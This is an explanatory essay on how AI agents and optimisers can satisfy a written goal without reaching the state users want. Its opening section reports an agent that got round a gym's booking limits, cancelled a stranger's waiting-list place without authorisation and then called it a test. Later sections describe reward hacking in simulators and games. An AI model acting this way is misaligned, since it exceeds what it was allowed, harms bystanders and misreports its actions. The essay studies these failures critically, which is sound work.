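# Getting powerful networked computers to reach the state the user wants

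## What it means for a computer to reach the state a user wants

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that takes a goal from a person and chooses and carries out its own steps towards it. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) explains that agents work with resources such as internet access and their users' personal information, often with nobody watching. Whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question, an agent makes changes, such as making a booking or payment, deleting a file, or altering the hours a heating system runs. An agent can meet the goal as worded without reaching the state the user wanted. People state a goal in a few words and leave most of what they want unsaid, and a machine with a network connection, a great deal of data and much computing power may satisfy those words in a way nobody had thought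 of.

### The gym booking

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported a small case of this kind. A man named Andrew was experimenting with OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model use websites, calendars, email and payment services. He ran it on Anthropic's model Claude. According to a retelling in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, he asked the agent to book his morning workouts because booking them had become a chore, and the agent found a way around the gym's limit on how far ahead members could book.

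Andrew then asked whether the agent could move him up the waiting list for a class later that week, where he was fourth. The agent tried cancelling the entry of the person in first place. The booking software did not check whether the agent was authorised to do that, so the cancellation went through, and the agent told Andrew he had moved from fourth to third. He told it to put the person back, but it could not. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent apologised and said the person would have to rejoin the list themselves. Andrew then had the agent write to the software's supplier to describe the flaw.

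The coverage goes back to that one ABC report, and the retellings disagree. The most careful is a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber security agency. ASD says the assistant reserved classes beyond the permitted time, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. It doesn't say how far ahead the bookings ran or where Andrew ended up on the list. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, quotes an account that puts the bookings "several weeks" ahead, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts them months ahead. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* puts Andrew first at the end, which contradicts the agent's own message. He had been fourth, so removing one person ahead of him would have left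 him third. The location, Melbourne, comes from OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents. The entry's summary is AI-generated.

The whole story calls for caution. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, and Information Age found much public scepticism for that reason. He first described the incident earlier in the year, well before it became news, according to The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026). The member who lost the place remains unidentified. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading laboratories usually reject such behaviour. The case therefore doesn't show how often agents do this. It is useful because it shows most of the problem on a small scale, where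 the loss was a place in a gym queue.

### Whose wishes count

One reader who commented under Schneier's post asked why Andrew should have been alarmed, given that he had asked to move up and the agent had moved him up. On this view, the agent did what its user wanted, and it is someone else who has cause to complain. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, similarly told Tuquero that an agent hacking is essentially no different from a chess program beating him. He may not like it, he said, but the program is only pursuing its objectives.

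ASD instead treated the case as goal misalignment. It said the removal achieved the task, but in a way that the user had neither intended nor explicitly approved. Niusha Shafiabady, who heads the IT discipline at Australian Catholic University, called it a "textbook alignment failure" in Information Age and said that the agent had interpreted the goal literally. But she considered fragile infrastructure the greater risk, since the gap in the gym's software already existed and the agent found it faster than a person would have.

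The word "literally" is doubtful here, because Andrew had literally asked only whether something was possible, which calls for a yes or no. The agent treated his question as an instruction, as people often do, usually rightly, and carried it out. In its message, the agent called the cancellation a test, but the waiting list was live, so the cancellation was real.

It is harder to tell what Andrew intended. He tried to reverse the removal, which is good evidence that he did not want it. But jumping a queue always disadvantages the people ahead, and he presumably knew that. He may have had in mind some route that the gym allowed. Or he may have had nothing particular in mind and realized what he minded only when he saw it done. This is common, and it is a problem for any scheme that expects users to write down all their wishes beforehand.

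The outcome also matters to people who never gave the agent an instruction. The person in first place held that place under the gym's rules, and the gym had decided how far ahead its members could book. Both would have had grounds to object even if Andrew had been delighted with the result. The early bookings are the clearer example, because the coverage mentions no objection from him to those. They apparently matched his wishes, yet the OECD entry counts them as a possible harm to other members' fair access. A test that looks only for conflict with the user's intention would miss this. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told Tuquero that developers train language models to follow users' instructions, which can conflict with other things people expect of an agent, such as not hacking into systems. It is not obvious that criminal law would cover such cases, because according to IBTimes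 UK the relevant Australian offences require proof that a person knew the access or the change was unauthorised, and Andrew had only asked about a gym class.

The simplest approach is to treat other people's claims as limits on what a system may do for anyone, and to use "intended" only for what the user wants.

### The terms and the cycle

A *system* is the computer, its software and everything it can read or change over the network. An *agent* is a system that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal. The *state* is the condition, at a given moment, of the devices, records and surroundings that the system can affect. At the gym, it was the bookings and the order of the queue. The *intended state* is the one the user wants, including everything they would want left unchanged.

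A *postcondition* is what must be true after the task, with the right values. Here, Andrew must be on the list for the right class on the right day, and higher than fourth. A *frame condition* is what must not have changed, such as the other members' entries. There are usually far more frame conditions than postconditions, and hardly anyone states them. A *side effect* is a change the user did not ask for. Many are harmless, such as a line in a server's log or a confirmation email, but the stranger's removal broke a frame condition.

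The *written goal* is the instruction, score or test that steers the system, as distinct from the state the user wants. Written goals rely on *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for what the user cares about. For example, a position in a queue stands in for getting into the class. *Search* is any process that produces candidate plans and keeps those that do best on the written goal. An *unanticipated solution* is a plan that meets the goal in a way its designers did not foresee, and some of these are welcome. *Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, means meeting the written goal in a way that defeats its purpose. ASD's notice uses the term "specification gaming" in connection with the gym case, but it fits only roughly. The purpose of moving up the queue was to get into the class, and the removal served that purpose but broke a frame condition.

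A *verifier*, which may be a program, a model or a person, must then decide whether a plan or a result is acceptable. A *false pass* occurs when the verifier accepts an outcome the user does not want, and a *false rejection* occurs when it rejects one the user does want.

In use, these parts form a cycle:

1. The user makes a request.
2. The agent, or a programmer before it, turns the request into a written goal.
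3. A search produces plans and picks one.
4. The agent acts.
5. It observes what it can of the new state.
6. A verifier checks the result. It may also have checked the plan before step 4.
7. If the check fails, correction follows: undoing the step, repairing the damage, or going round again.

A single errand can take an agent through many such rounds, with each observation feeding the next search.

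At the gym, the written goal was roughly to get Andrew a better place in the queue. The agent found that it could cancel a stranger's place, did so, and then observed that Andrew was third. This was progress towards the written goal and the agent reported it as such, but the report was a false pass. Andrew, the second verifier, rejected the result after the change was live. The agent couldn't correct it because the software allowed it to take a stranger off the list but not to put one back. ASD recommends that a person review and approve what an agent does, especially where other users may be involved. If approval had been required in advance, Andrew would have checked the cancellation before the agent made it.

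From step 3 onwards, the system compares everything with the written goal. A mistake in that goal therefore goes undetected through the search, the action and the agent's own check, until somebody compares the result with the intended state.

### Trying and succeeding

This worry is much older than AI agents. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), wrote in *Science* about machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for people to interfere once they have started. He warned that anyone who uses such a machine had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. Andrew could not interfere either, because he learned of the cancellation from a message that it had gone through, and by then he could not undo it.

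Programmers meanwhile tried to make machines correct users' mistakes. A columnist recalls, in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a command called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", on an old Symbolics Lisp Machine, a computer built for the programming language Lisp. When a line of input produced an error, the user could type DWIM and the machine would try to work out what the user had meant. It succeeded surprisingly often. But the user typed DWIM after an error, and a machine can do something the user doesn't want without producing one. The same column describes a programmer who wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, and the Roomba started driving backwards. The machine registered no error, just as the gym's software registered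 none when it accepted the cancellation.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined the aim in 2018: an AI system is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Christiano meant the definition to describe the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. In his example, an assistant that buys apples because it mistakenly thinks its employer likes them is still aligned, even though the employer prefers oranges. An aligned assistant could also misunderstand an instruction or fail to see that a step has a bad side effect.

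Success, by contrast, depends on the resulting state. A system can try to do what the user wants and fail, like the assistant with the apples, and a system with a different goal can succeed if that goal happens to coincide with the user's. The difference in goals matters when a system needs repair. More information, or a question to the user, helps an assistant that has misunderstood, but the same information may only make a system with another goal better at pursuing that goal. Either system can produce a good outcome, so inspecting the result cannot show for certain which one produced it.

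A single bad outcome is also compatible with both. The gym agent wrote that it should have been more careful. A helpful system that had misjudged might write that, but a language model can produce the sentence whatever led to the cancellation. The apology is relevant to an objection in the Quanta Magazine column, that people discussing alignment mostly imagine a machine that surpasses humans at every cognitive task but lacks common sense. Once Andrew complained, the model could apparently state the ordinary norm about other people's bookings, but this ability had not prevented the cancellation.

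Christiano himself called the definition imprecise. It is unclear what "intention" means for a machine, and he thought "what the operator wants" was even more problematic. Other researchers objected that separating motives from ability treats some hard tasks as matters of ability, which may make them look less urgent than they are. These tasks include helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. A simpler problem is that the definition mentions only the operator. In the gym case, an agent working for a ruthless member could remove the stranger and still count as aligned.

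### A household example

Take an invented household. A controller runs the heating and charges the electric car, and the electricity bill is 200 euros a month. The user tells it: "cut the electricity bill and keep the house comfortable". A program needs something it can compute, so the written goal becomes the lowest monthly bill with the hallway sensor at 19 degrees or more. The controller looks for the plan *p* that

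minimises bill(*p*), subject to sensor(*p*) ≥ 19 °C.

Its search produces four plans, and all four satisfy the condition on the sensor.

| Plan | What the controller does | Monthly bill | Rank on the written goal | What the user finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Moves car charging to the cheaper night tariff | 160 euros | 4th | A warm house and a charged car |
| B | Heats only the hallway | 110 euros | 2nd | Cold bedrooms, a cold kitchen |
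| C | Never charges the car | 120 euros | 3rd | A warm house and a flat battery |
| D | Puts a warm lamp beside the sensor | 90 euros | 1st | A cold house, hallway included |

The written goal ranks D first. The user would accept only A, which comes last.

The three bad plans fail in different ways. Under plan B, the sensor correctly reads 19 degrees in the hallway, but that reading was meant to represent the whole house. Under plan D, the reading is wrong even for the hallway, because the lamp warms the sensor while the heating stays off. Plans B and D are both reward hacking. Plan C leaves the house as comfortable as before but breaks a frame condition that the user never mentioned, since hardly anyone who asks for a lower bill thinks to add that the car should still run.

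Correcting the goal one complaint at a time is slow. If the user forbids the lamp, the controller moves to plan B. If the user then insists on warm bedrooms and a warm kitchen, it moves to plan C. It chooses plan A only after the third correction, and gets there that soon only because this household has just four plans to choose from.

A controller in this house can also reach the state the user wants without trying to, or try and fail. Suppose the controller still aims only for the lowest bill, but can change nothing except the hours at which the car takes its usual charge. It would choose plan A, and the house would reach the intended state. Another controller might choose plan A because it is trying to do exactly what the user wants, but leave the car half charged on the one morning the user has to set off at three, because nobody had told it about the flight.

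## Turning a request into a goal the system can pursue

The controller that left the car half charged lacked one fact, the early flight. Most requests leave out far more. "Cut the electricity bill and keep the house comfortable" doesn't specify a room, temperature, hour or device, and someone or something has to supply all of these before a program can compute anything. A programmer may do this months in advance, for example by picking a sensor, or a language model may do it in a second or two.

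*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the loss mathematically. A person's true wishes are a function *r\** that gives every possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. Nobody can write *r\** down exactly, so the agent pursues a proxy, *r̂*. The paper assumes that, given *r\**, the proxy is independent of how the environment behaves. This means that people use what they know of their own wishes to set the goal, but have no special knowledge of what the machine will be able to do. For example, whoever chose the hallway sensor wanted a warm house and hadn't considered lamps.

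### Filling the gaps in a smart home

In *Sasha*, King, Yu and colleagues (2024) sorted household commands by how fully they specify the device, the action and, for standing instructions, the trigger. "Turn on the kitchen light at 8am" is well specified. "Lighten up the kitchen in the morning" is moderately under-specified, because it only hints at all three, and "help me wake up" is completely under-specified. They wrote 40 commands of the two vaguer kinds and gave each to a language model, along with a list of the rooms, devices and sensors in one of three simulated homes. The simplest home had only lights, and the richest added heating, entertainment, security, a robot vacuum and kitchen appliances. Twenty people then rated GPT-4's plans, with five ratings for each plan.

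The work dates from 2023, so its scores are outdated, but the raters' disagreements are still instructive. Raters consistently liked 47% of the plans. For example, when asked to lower the power bill in the home that had only lights, GPT-4 proposed switching them off in rooms where nobody had moved for a while. Raters were split on another 40%. When told to turn off the thermostat "when I don't need it", GPT-4 turned it off whenever the living room was comfortable. One rater was very satisfied, while another wanted it off when nobody was home. Even a better model couldn't have settled this from the request alone, because the raters wanted different things.

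King and colleagues sorted the complaints into seven types. Five concerned devices: the plan used an irrelevant device because the home had no suitable one, left out a relevant one, added unnecessary ones, invented one, or chose a questionable setting. The other two were a poorly chosen sensor and an illogical trigger value. Raters were harshest when the model acted even though the home had no suitable device. In a home without a vacuum cleaner, GPT-4 responded to "stop cleaning after sunset" by having the smart speaker stop the cleaning.

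Their own system, Sasha, splits the job into five steps. It checks whether any device suits the goal, picks out the relevant ones, plans, carries out the plan and takes feedback. With GPT-4, this cut the share of commands on which the system acted without a suitable device from 16% to about 1%, but raised wrongful refusals from zero to 4%. The checking step asks for more information only when it finds no suitable device, so it doesn't ask when it has found one but the request is ambiguous, which was the problem with the thermostat.

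Seven people then tried Sasha in a test home and gave it 198 commands. They corrected its plans about once for every four commands. A woman on her way out asked for everything to be off, and objected when the robot vacuum kept running. The vacuum also ran when a man was leaving for work, and he said he would expect this in an ideal scenario.

*SMH-Bench* (2026), published in June by researchers at the appliance maker Midea and four universities, is a much larger test, with 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. GPT-5 generated the tasks, a simulator checked that each had a workable solution, and people audited the results. To pass a control task, an agent must set the target devices to the right values and leave all other devices unchanged, so the test covers both postconditions and frame conditions. The paper tests 13 models in two settings. In the first, the model gets a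 full description of the home and answers once. In the second, it gets only a list of rooms and devices and must query for the rest.

Gemini-3.1-Pro did best, passing 85.2% of tasks when it could query the home and 83.5% when it answered in one go. On ambiguous requests, querying raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate from 61.3% to 91.3%. Standing rules, such as turning on the stair lights whenever a sensor detects someone, were the hardest, with no model passing more than 70.7%. When querying, Gemini-3.1-Pro passed 90.2% of tasks in the small homes but 78.6% in the largest, which have many more devices and rooms that a request could refer to.

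These scores depend on what counts as the right answer. In one task the user says "I am going to rest for a while", and the expected result is light music from an unmuted speaker. An agent that dimmed the lights would presumably fail. Since nobody lives in the simulated home, GPT-5 guessed the user's intention, and an auditor found the guess reasonable. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with one plausible reading of the request, and the Sasha raters showed that plausible readings can differ widely.

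*SMH-Bench* also instructs its models to act when the context points to a single device, function and setting, and to ask when there are several reasonable interpretations or something essential is missing. They must not assume that a request covers every device of a kind unless the user says something like "all" or "whole home".

### The written goal as evidence

A system can also treat its written goal as evidence of what the person who wrote it wanted, rather than as final. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes this approach and interprets the goal in light of the situations that person had in mind. It assumes that people tend to write goals that work well in those situations, so how a goal performs elsewhere is weak evidence of what they wanted.

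Let *w* be a candidate for the true intention, expressed as weights on features of the outcome such as warmth and cost. Let *g* be the written goal and *E* the environment it was written for, and let φ(*g*, *E*) be the average features that result when a machine pursues *g* in *E*. Then

P(*w* | *g*, *E*) ∝ P(*w*) · exp(β *w*·φ(*g*, *E*)) / Z(*w*).

P(*w*) is how plausible the intention was beforehand. The product *w*·φ(*g*, *E*) is how good the resulting behaviour would be if *w* were the true intention, and β is how skilled the system believes the author is at writing goals. Z(*w*) sums the same exponential over all the goals the author could have written, so an intention isn't favoured merely because every goal scores well under it.

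Suppose the user of the household controller wrote "hallway sensor at 19 degrees or more" in a house with one heating circuit, where all the rooms warmed and cooled together. The user might have wanted a warm hallway or a warm house. Any action the controller could take in that house scores the same under both intentions, so the written goal doesn't change the probability of either. Then someone fits a valve to every radiator, and the controller can save 90 euros a month by heating only the hallway. This is a net gain of 90 euros if the user cares only about the hallway, but a net loss of 110 if the user wants the whole house warm and cold bedrooms are as bad as losing 200 euros. Moving the car's charging to the night tariff saves 40 euros either way.

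The controller could handle this uncertainty by choosing the plan with the highest average value. If it put the probability that the user wants a warm house at only 0.1, it would heat just the hallway, which is worth 70 on average, more than the night tariff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had their agent sample likely intentions and choose the plan with the best worst-case result across the sample. The controller would then choose the night tariff, as long as the sample included the warm house.

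They tested the method on a grid map. The designer wrote a goal for terrain made of dirt and grass, and the robot then had to cross a map where 5% of the cells were lava, which the goal did not mention. Robots that used the inference and planned for the worst case entered the lava much less often than robots that followed the goal literally. This held even when the robot had no "lava" label and received only raw readings, though results were worse when a classifier had first assigned every cell to one of the familiar types.

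The robot's caution also makes it avoid new things that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold. The method needs a lot of information in advance. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) takes as given the written goal, the range of goals the designer could have chosen, and the behaviour each would produce. The true intention must also be among the candidate goals. If the candidates mention only warmth and cost, the system cannot infer that the user wants the car charged.

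More data about the user helps by giving the system more written goals to learn from. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a designer writes a separate goal for each of several environments, and the robot infers the one intention behind them all. A household already has similar data, such as last winter's heating schedule, the holiday setting and the night somebody turned up the heat in the nursery. But the method assumes that, given the intention, the person wrote each goal independently. If a user copies the same hallway setting from one year's schedule to the next for five years, the system would treat that one choice as five independent pieces of evidence.

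### A goal that only the user knows

An assistance game lets an assistant pursue a person's goal without anyone having to write the goal down. Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) introduced the idea, the latter as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a game in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), where *s* is the state, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are their actions and θ is the goal. Only the person knows θ. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible goal and uses the history so far to choose actions that maximize the expected total reward.

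Because a wrong guess about θ lowers the assistant's reward, it has a reason to watch, wait and ask. It gains nothing by merely looking helpful, since the reward depends on θ and not on the person's approval. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with the usual training of chatbots, in which people rate single responses. Raters can be fooled, and a model trained to get a high rating on its next message has little reason to ask a question instead of answering.

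For a decade, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in Minecraft with about 10^400 possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person sees the blueprint. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. A standard learning algorithm did badly because most blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers' algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the blueprint and the person's next moves, then uses those predictions to simulate sequences of actions and plan. With a simulated person, it built 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3%. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared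 with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. If a participant removed one block from a wall that was too high, AssistanceZero would remove the rest of the row.

This is good evidence that the mathematics can work on a large problem, but the conditions were favorable. The participants had an exact goal in front of them, whereas Andrew at the gym may not have had one at all. Mistakes were also easy to undo, since a wrong block can be broken. And although the theory gives an assistant a reason to ask questions, the Minecraft assistant had no way to do so. It could only move, place and break blocks, and it learned by watching. Laidlaw and colleagues propose extending the method to language models, which could ask questions.

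The method also depends on a model of how people behave. Simulated people who pursued the goal as well as possible built faster than real players and predicted their behavior poorly. The best assistants came from a model that combined planning with imitation of recorded players. In a home, personal data would help mainly by improving this model. The data would mislead if it came from someone other than the person speaking, which can easily happen when two adults share an account, or if the person's life had changed since it was recorded.

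### Learning from what people have already arranged

People also leave evidence of their preferences in their surroundings. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, use the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in it. If people have been walking around that room for months and the vase is still whole, they have probably taken care not to knock it over. For each possible set of preferences, the method calculates how likely a person with those preferences would be to leave the room as the robot finds it, by adding up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to that state.

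Of the three approaches, only this one directly addresses frame conditions, the things users rarely mention. In the household example, a newly installed controller that finds the car plugged in every evening and full every morning can infer that somebody wants it charged. That inference would count against a plan that never charges the car, even though the user didn't mention driving in the request.

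The inference works only where keeping things as they are took effort. The tests all used small grid worlds. In one, the vase stood where the person would never have walked, so finding it intact was no evidence that the person cared about it, and the method did not protect it. The method also needs a good model of how the room would have changed by itself. Years of sensor logs would help, but they also record neglect. A bedroom radiator that has been cold since 2022 may reflect a preference for sleeping in the cold, or a stuck valve that nobody has fixed.

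### When a question is worth asking

All three methods give the system probabilities, and the obvious way to improve those probabilities is to ask questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to dealing with badly written goals. But questions take time and attention, and users would soon switch off a controller that asked about every lamp.

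Suppose the controller is thinking of letting the bedrooms cool during the day. The user would welcome this with probability 0.7, which is worth 50, and would hate it with probability 0.3, a loss of 200. Doing nothing is worth 0. Acting without asking is worth

0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 200 = −25.

A question costs 2. If the user answers correctly, the controller cools the bedrooms only when that is welcome, and asking is worth

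0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 0 − 2 = 33.

More generally, let *p* be the probability that the action is welcome, *G* the gain if it is, *L* the loss if it isn't, and *c* the loss from asking. Asking is better than acting when (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *c*, and better than doing nothing when *pG* is greater than *c*. With the numbers above, the controller should ask whenever *p* is between 0.04 and 0.99. The answer changes when a mistake does little harm. If the action is dimming a lamp, with the same probabilities and a gain or loss of 5, acting is worth 2 and asking 1.5, so the controller should dim the lamp without asking.

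The calculation assumes that the user knows the answer. If users answer wrongly with probability *e*, in either direction, the value of asking about the bedrooms falls to 33 − 95*e*, which stays above zero until about one answer in three is wrong. Users might well answer a question like "Shall I optimise the heating?" wrongly that often, because they can say yes without picturing a cold bedroom.

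The rule in *SMH-Bench* depends only on whether the request has a single reasonable interpretation, not on the stakes, so it treats unlocking the front door the same as dimming a lamp. Judged by that rule, models err in both directions. The table shows how many errors four models made when answering in one go from a full description of the home.

| Model | Asked when it should have acted | Acted when it should have asked |
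|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 33 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 26 |

These counts don't give the rate at which each model fails to ask, because only some of the 1,100 tasks called for a question. But they do show that Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to go ahead without asking, while GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 tended to ask needlessly. Which is worse depends on what is at stake. If one unwelcome action is as bad as a hundred needless questions, as in the bedroom example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would come out worst, even though it made the fewest errors of this kind overall. It might come out best if every task were as minor as switching on a lamp.

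### Understanding a request and acting on it

Language models may have made all this machinery unnecessary. Earlier programs lacked the information that people who want a warm house want warm bedrooms. A language model trained on text about many thousands of houses could infer this at once. There is fairly good evidence that models can make such inferences. In 2023, GPT-4 could relate a power bill to lights left on in empty rooms, and by 2026 the best models were passing over 90% of the ambiguous requests in *SMH-Bench* when they could query the home.

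Knowing what somebody meant does not ensure that a system will act on it. After the gym agent cancelled a stranger's place, it could explain what was wrong with doing so. Understanding helps only if it affects which actions the system chooses. If the written goal is still a sensor reading or a test score, the search keeps the plans that do best on that number, even if the model could have explained what was wrong with them. The harder it searches, the more the gap between that number and what the user wants can matter. Training can also make the problem worse, as when raters reward a confident answer over a clarifying question.

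A model can also understand a request and fail to carry it out through ordinary incompetence. In one *SMH-Bench* task, a model understood that a reception room should feel warm and welcoming, but it used so many of its ten permitted calls to inspect individual lights that it adjusted only one of them and never got to the music or the air conditioning.

A defender of language models could answer that the goal should be the model's own judgement of whether the user would want the result of each plan. This would improve on the hallway sensor and would probably rule out the lamp. But the model's judgement would then be the new proxy, and the thermostat raters showed that a good general idea of what people want can still be wrong about the person in the house. The argument is strongest for common, low-stakes requests, and weakest for unusual users and for actions that are hard to reverse.

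### Preferences and mistakes

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann raised a deeper difficulty in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). People make mistakes, so a system learning what they prefer must separate their preferences from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person's behaviour as the output of a planner, *p*, applied to a reward, *R*. The reward is what the person wants, and the planner is how they turn wants into actions, including all their biases and lapses. The system observes only the behaviour, *p*(*R*).

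Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same behaviour. A user who leaves the heating on all night may be perfectly rational and want it on, may have no preferences and act from fixed habit, or may want it off but always act against their own preferences. Each account can match everything the user has done and would do in any situation, so further observation can't rule any of them out.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this kind of problem, doesn't help here. The three odd accounts are about as simple as any account can be, because they require little more than a description of the behaviour itself. The account most of us would call true also has to specify sensible preferences and a list of human biases, so it is probably more complex.

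The result depends on the strong premises that the system has only behaviour as evidence, assumes nothing about how people's actions relate to what they want, and is guided only by simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the system needs further assumptions, which they call normative because no observation can establish them. All the methods above make some assumptions of this kind. Inverse reward design assumes that people write goals that work in the situations they have in mind, and assistance games assume a model of how the person acts. The Minecraft assistant helped real players using a model built from 18 recorded sessions by five people, so fairly modest assumptions can be enough for a narrow task.

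Asking the user does not avoid the result, because an answer is also behaviour. "I forgot to turn it off" is evidence of a mistake only if the system assumes that people usually report their mistakes honestly and correctly. People routinely make that assumption about each other, and language models have presumably picked it up from human writing. It works well enough when what people say matches what they do, but it helps little with a user who turns the heating up every evening and complains about the bill every month. The system must then decide whether the user is mistaken in turning up the heating or in complaining about the bill.

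## How a wide search finds solutions nobody anticipated

Once a system has worked out what the user wants, it still has to search for a way to achieve it. In the simplest kind of search, a program generates a random plan, scores it against the written goal, keeps it if it beats the best plan so far, and repeats. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones by altering and recombining the best. In reinforcement learning, the usual way to train game-playing programs, a program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to a high score. These methods produce new candidates in different ways, but they all use the score to select what to keep.

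The only limits on the candidates are the ones somebody has built in. The household controller could warm the hallway sensor with a lamp because no rule excluded lamps and the lamp improved the score. Most people trying to save on heating would never consider the lamp, because they know what the sensor is for. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about games and simulators. Human players respect many limits through common sense, whereas an AI agent "is bound only by what is actually implemented". The paper collects 26 first-hand accounts of AI surprising the people who built it, 16 of them new. The better-known ones include a racing boat that circled for points without finishing, a controller that exploited errors in a learned model of the game Doom, and a robot claw that only appeared to grip.

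### More plans than anyone can read

Suppose a household has five devices with four settings each, and the controller chooses a setting for every device in each of six periods of the day. That makes 30 choices with four options each, or 4^30 possible schedules, which is about 10^18. A designer reading one schedule a second would need about 37 billion years to read them all, and a computer testing a million a second would need about 37,000 years. A sixth device adds six more choices and multiplies the number of schedules by 4^6, or 4,096, so even a computer a thousand times faster would take about four times as long to test them all.

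Designers therefore reason about kinds of plan. A rule such as "never let a bedroom fall below 16 degrees" excludes an enormous number of schedules at once, including ones nobody has looked at. But it is no help against a kind of plan that never occurred to the designer, and such plans can be very rare and still turn up. Suppose one schedule in a billion meets the written goal through some flaw. If *q* is that fraction and a search tests *n* schedules at random, the chance that it comes across at least one of them is

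1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

A designer who tries a thousand schedules has about one chance in a million of finding the flaw. A search that tests a billion has a 63% chance, and one that tests ten billion is almost certain to find it. If the flaw scores high enough, the search keeps it.

Most real searches do better than random sampling because they use the scores of earlier tries to choose what to try next. If schedules similar to the flawed one also score a little above average, the search moves towards it and finds it in far fewer tries. If they score badly, the search may never find it.

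### Computing power and the hide-and-seek games

With more computing power, a search can test more candidates. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders scored +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. Neither team received a reward for handling the objects.

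After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls. Within 10 million more, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before the game began. The researchers believed this would be the last stage, but at around 380 million games the seekers started climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box across the arena to the shelter. The simulator let agents propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it took the box with it. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

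The team had predicted chasing, hiding and forts but not box surfing, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, said in a post that it had not known its environment supported some of these strategies. The hiders exploited other flaws too. In an early version with no boundary, they picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. Later they learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it out through the arena wall.

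The researchers followed the strategies by watching games and measuring how far boxes and ramps moved. Scores alone would have been a poor guide, because a team's score may not change when it learns something new. For instance, the hiders' score kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes.

If the run had stopped at 200 million games, the locked ramps would have been the last strategy the researchers saw, and they would have had no reason to expect another. The amount of play per training update also mattered. The agents reached the ramp defence in 34 hours when each update used 64,000 short stretches of play, but never reached it in the allotted number of games when each update used 16,000 or fewer.

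Whether box surfing was unwelcome is debatable. Baker and colleagues count it as one of six stages of increasing skill, while Dharna and colleagues list it among exploited weaknesses of the environment. It can please someone who wants inventive agents, but not someone who wants agents whose tricks would also work in a real room.

### Data as material for plans

Data gives the search more facts to build on. A controller with a year of readings might detect that the hallway sensor reads two degrees high when the afternoon sun falls on it. It could use that fact to correct the reading, or to leave the heating off.

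*AI Finds A Way* describes a case that suggests how knowledge can open up a loophole. NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987, and one research task asks an agent to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. Earlier learning methods had often failed. A group of researchers added a reward based on a language model's judgments of what looks like progress in NetHack, and their agent succeeded in an unprecedented 40% of attempts. When they looked at what it was doing, they found that it was staying on the first level, hunting for a monster called a yellow mold, and eating it. Eating the mold makes the player hallucinate, so every monster keeps changing appearance. Often one next to the agent would eventually look like the Oracle, and this counted as success because the scoring program checked only for the Oracle's symbol.

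The algorithms that researchers had previously tried on this task had not found the trick. The researchers guess that the language model's knowledge made the search stronger, letting it reach rarer parts of the game. That is plausible, but the account describes no experiment that tests this explanation against others.

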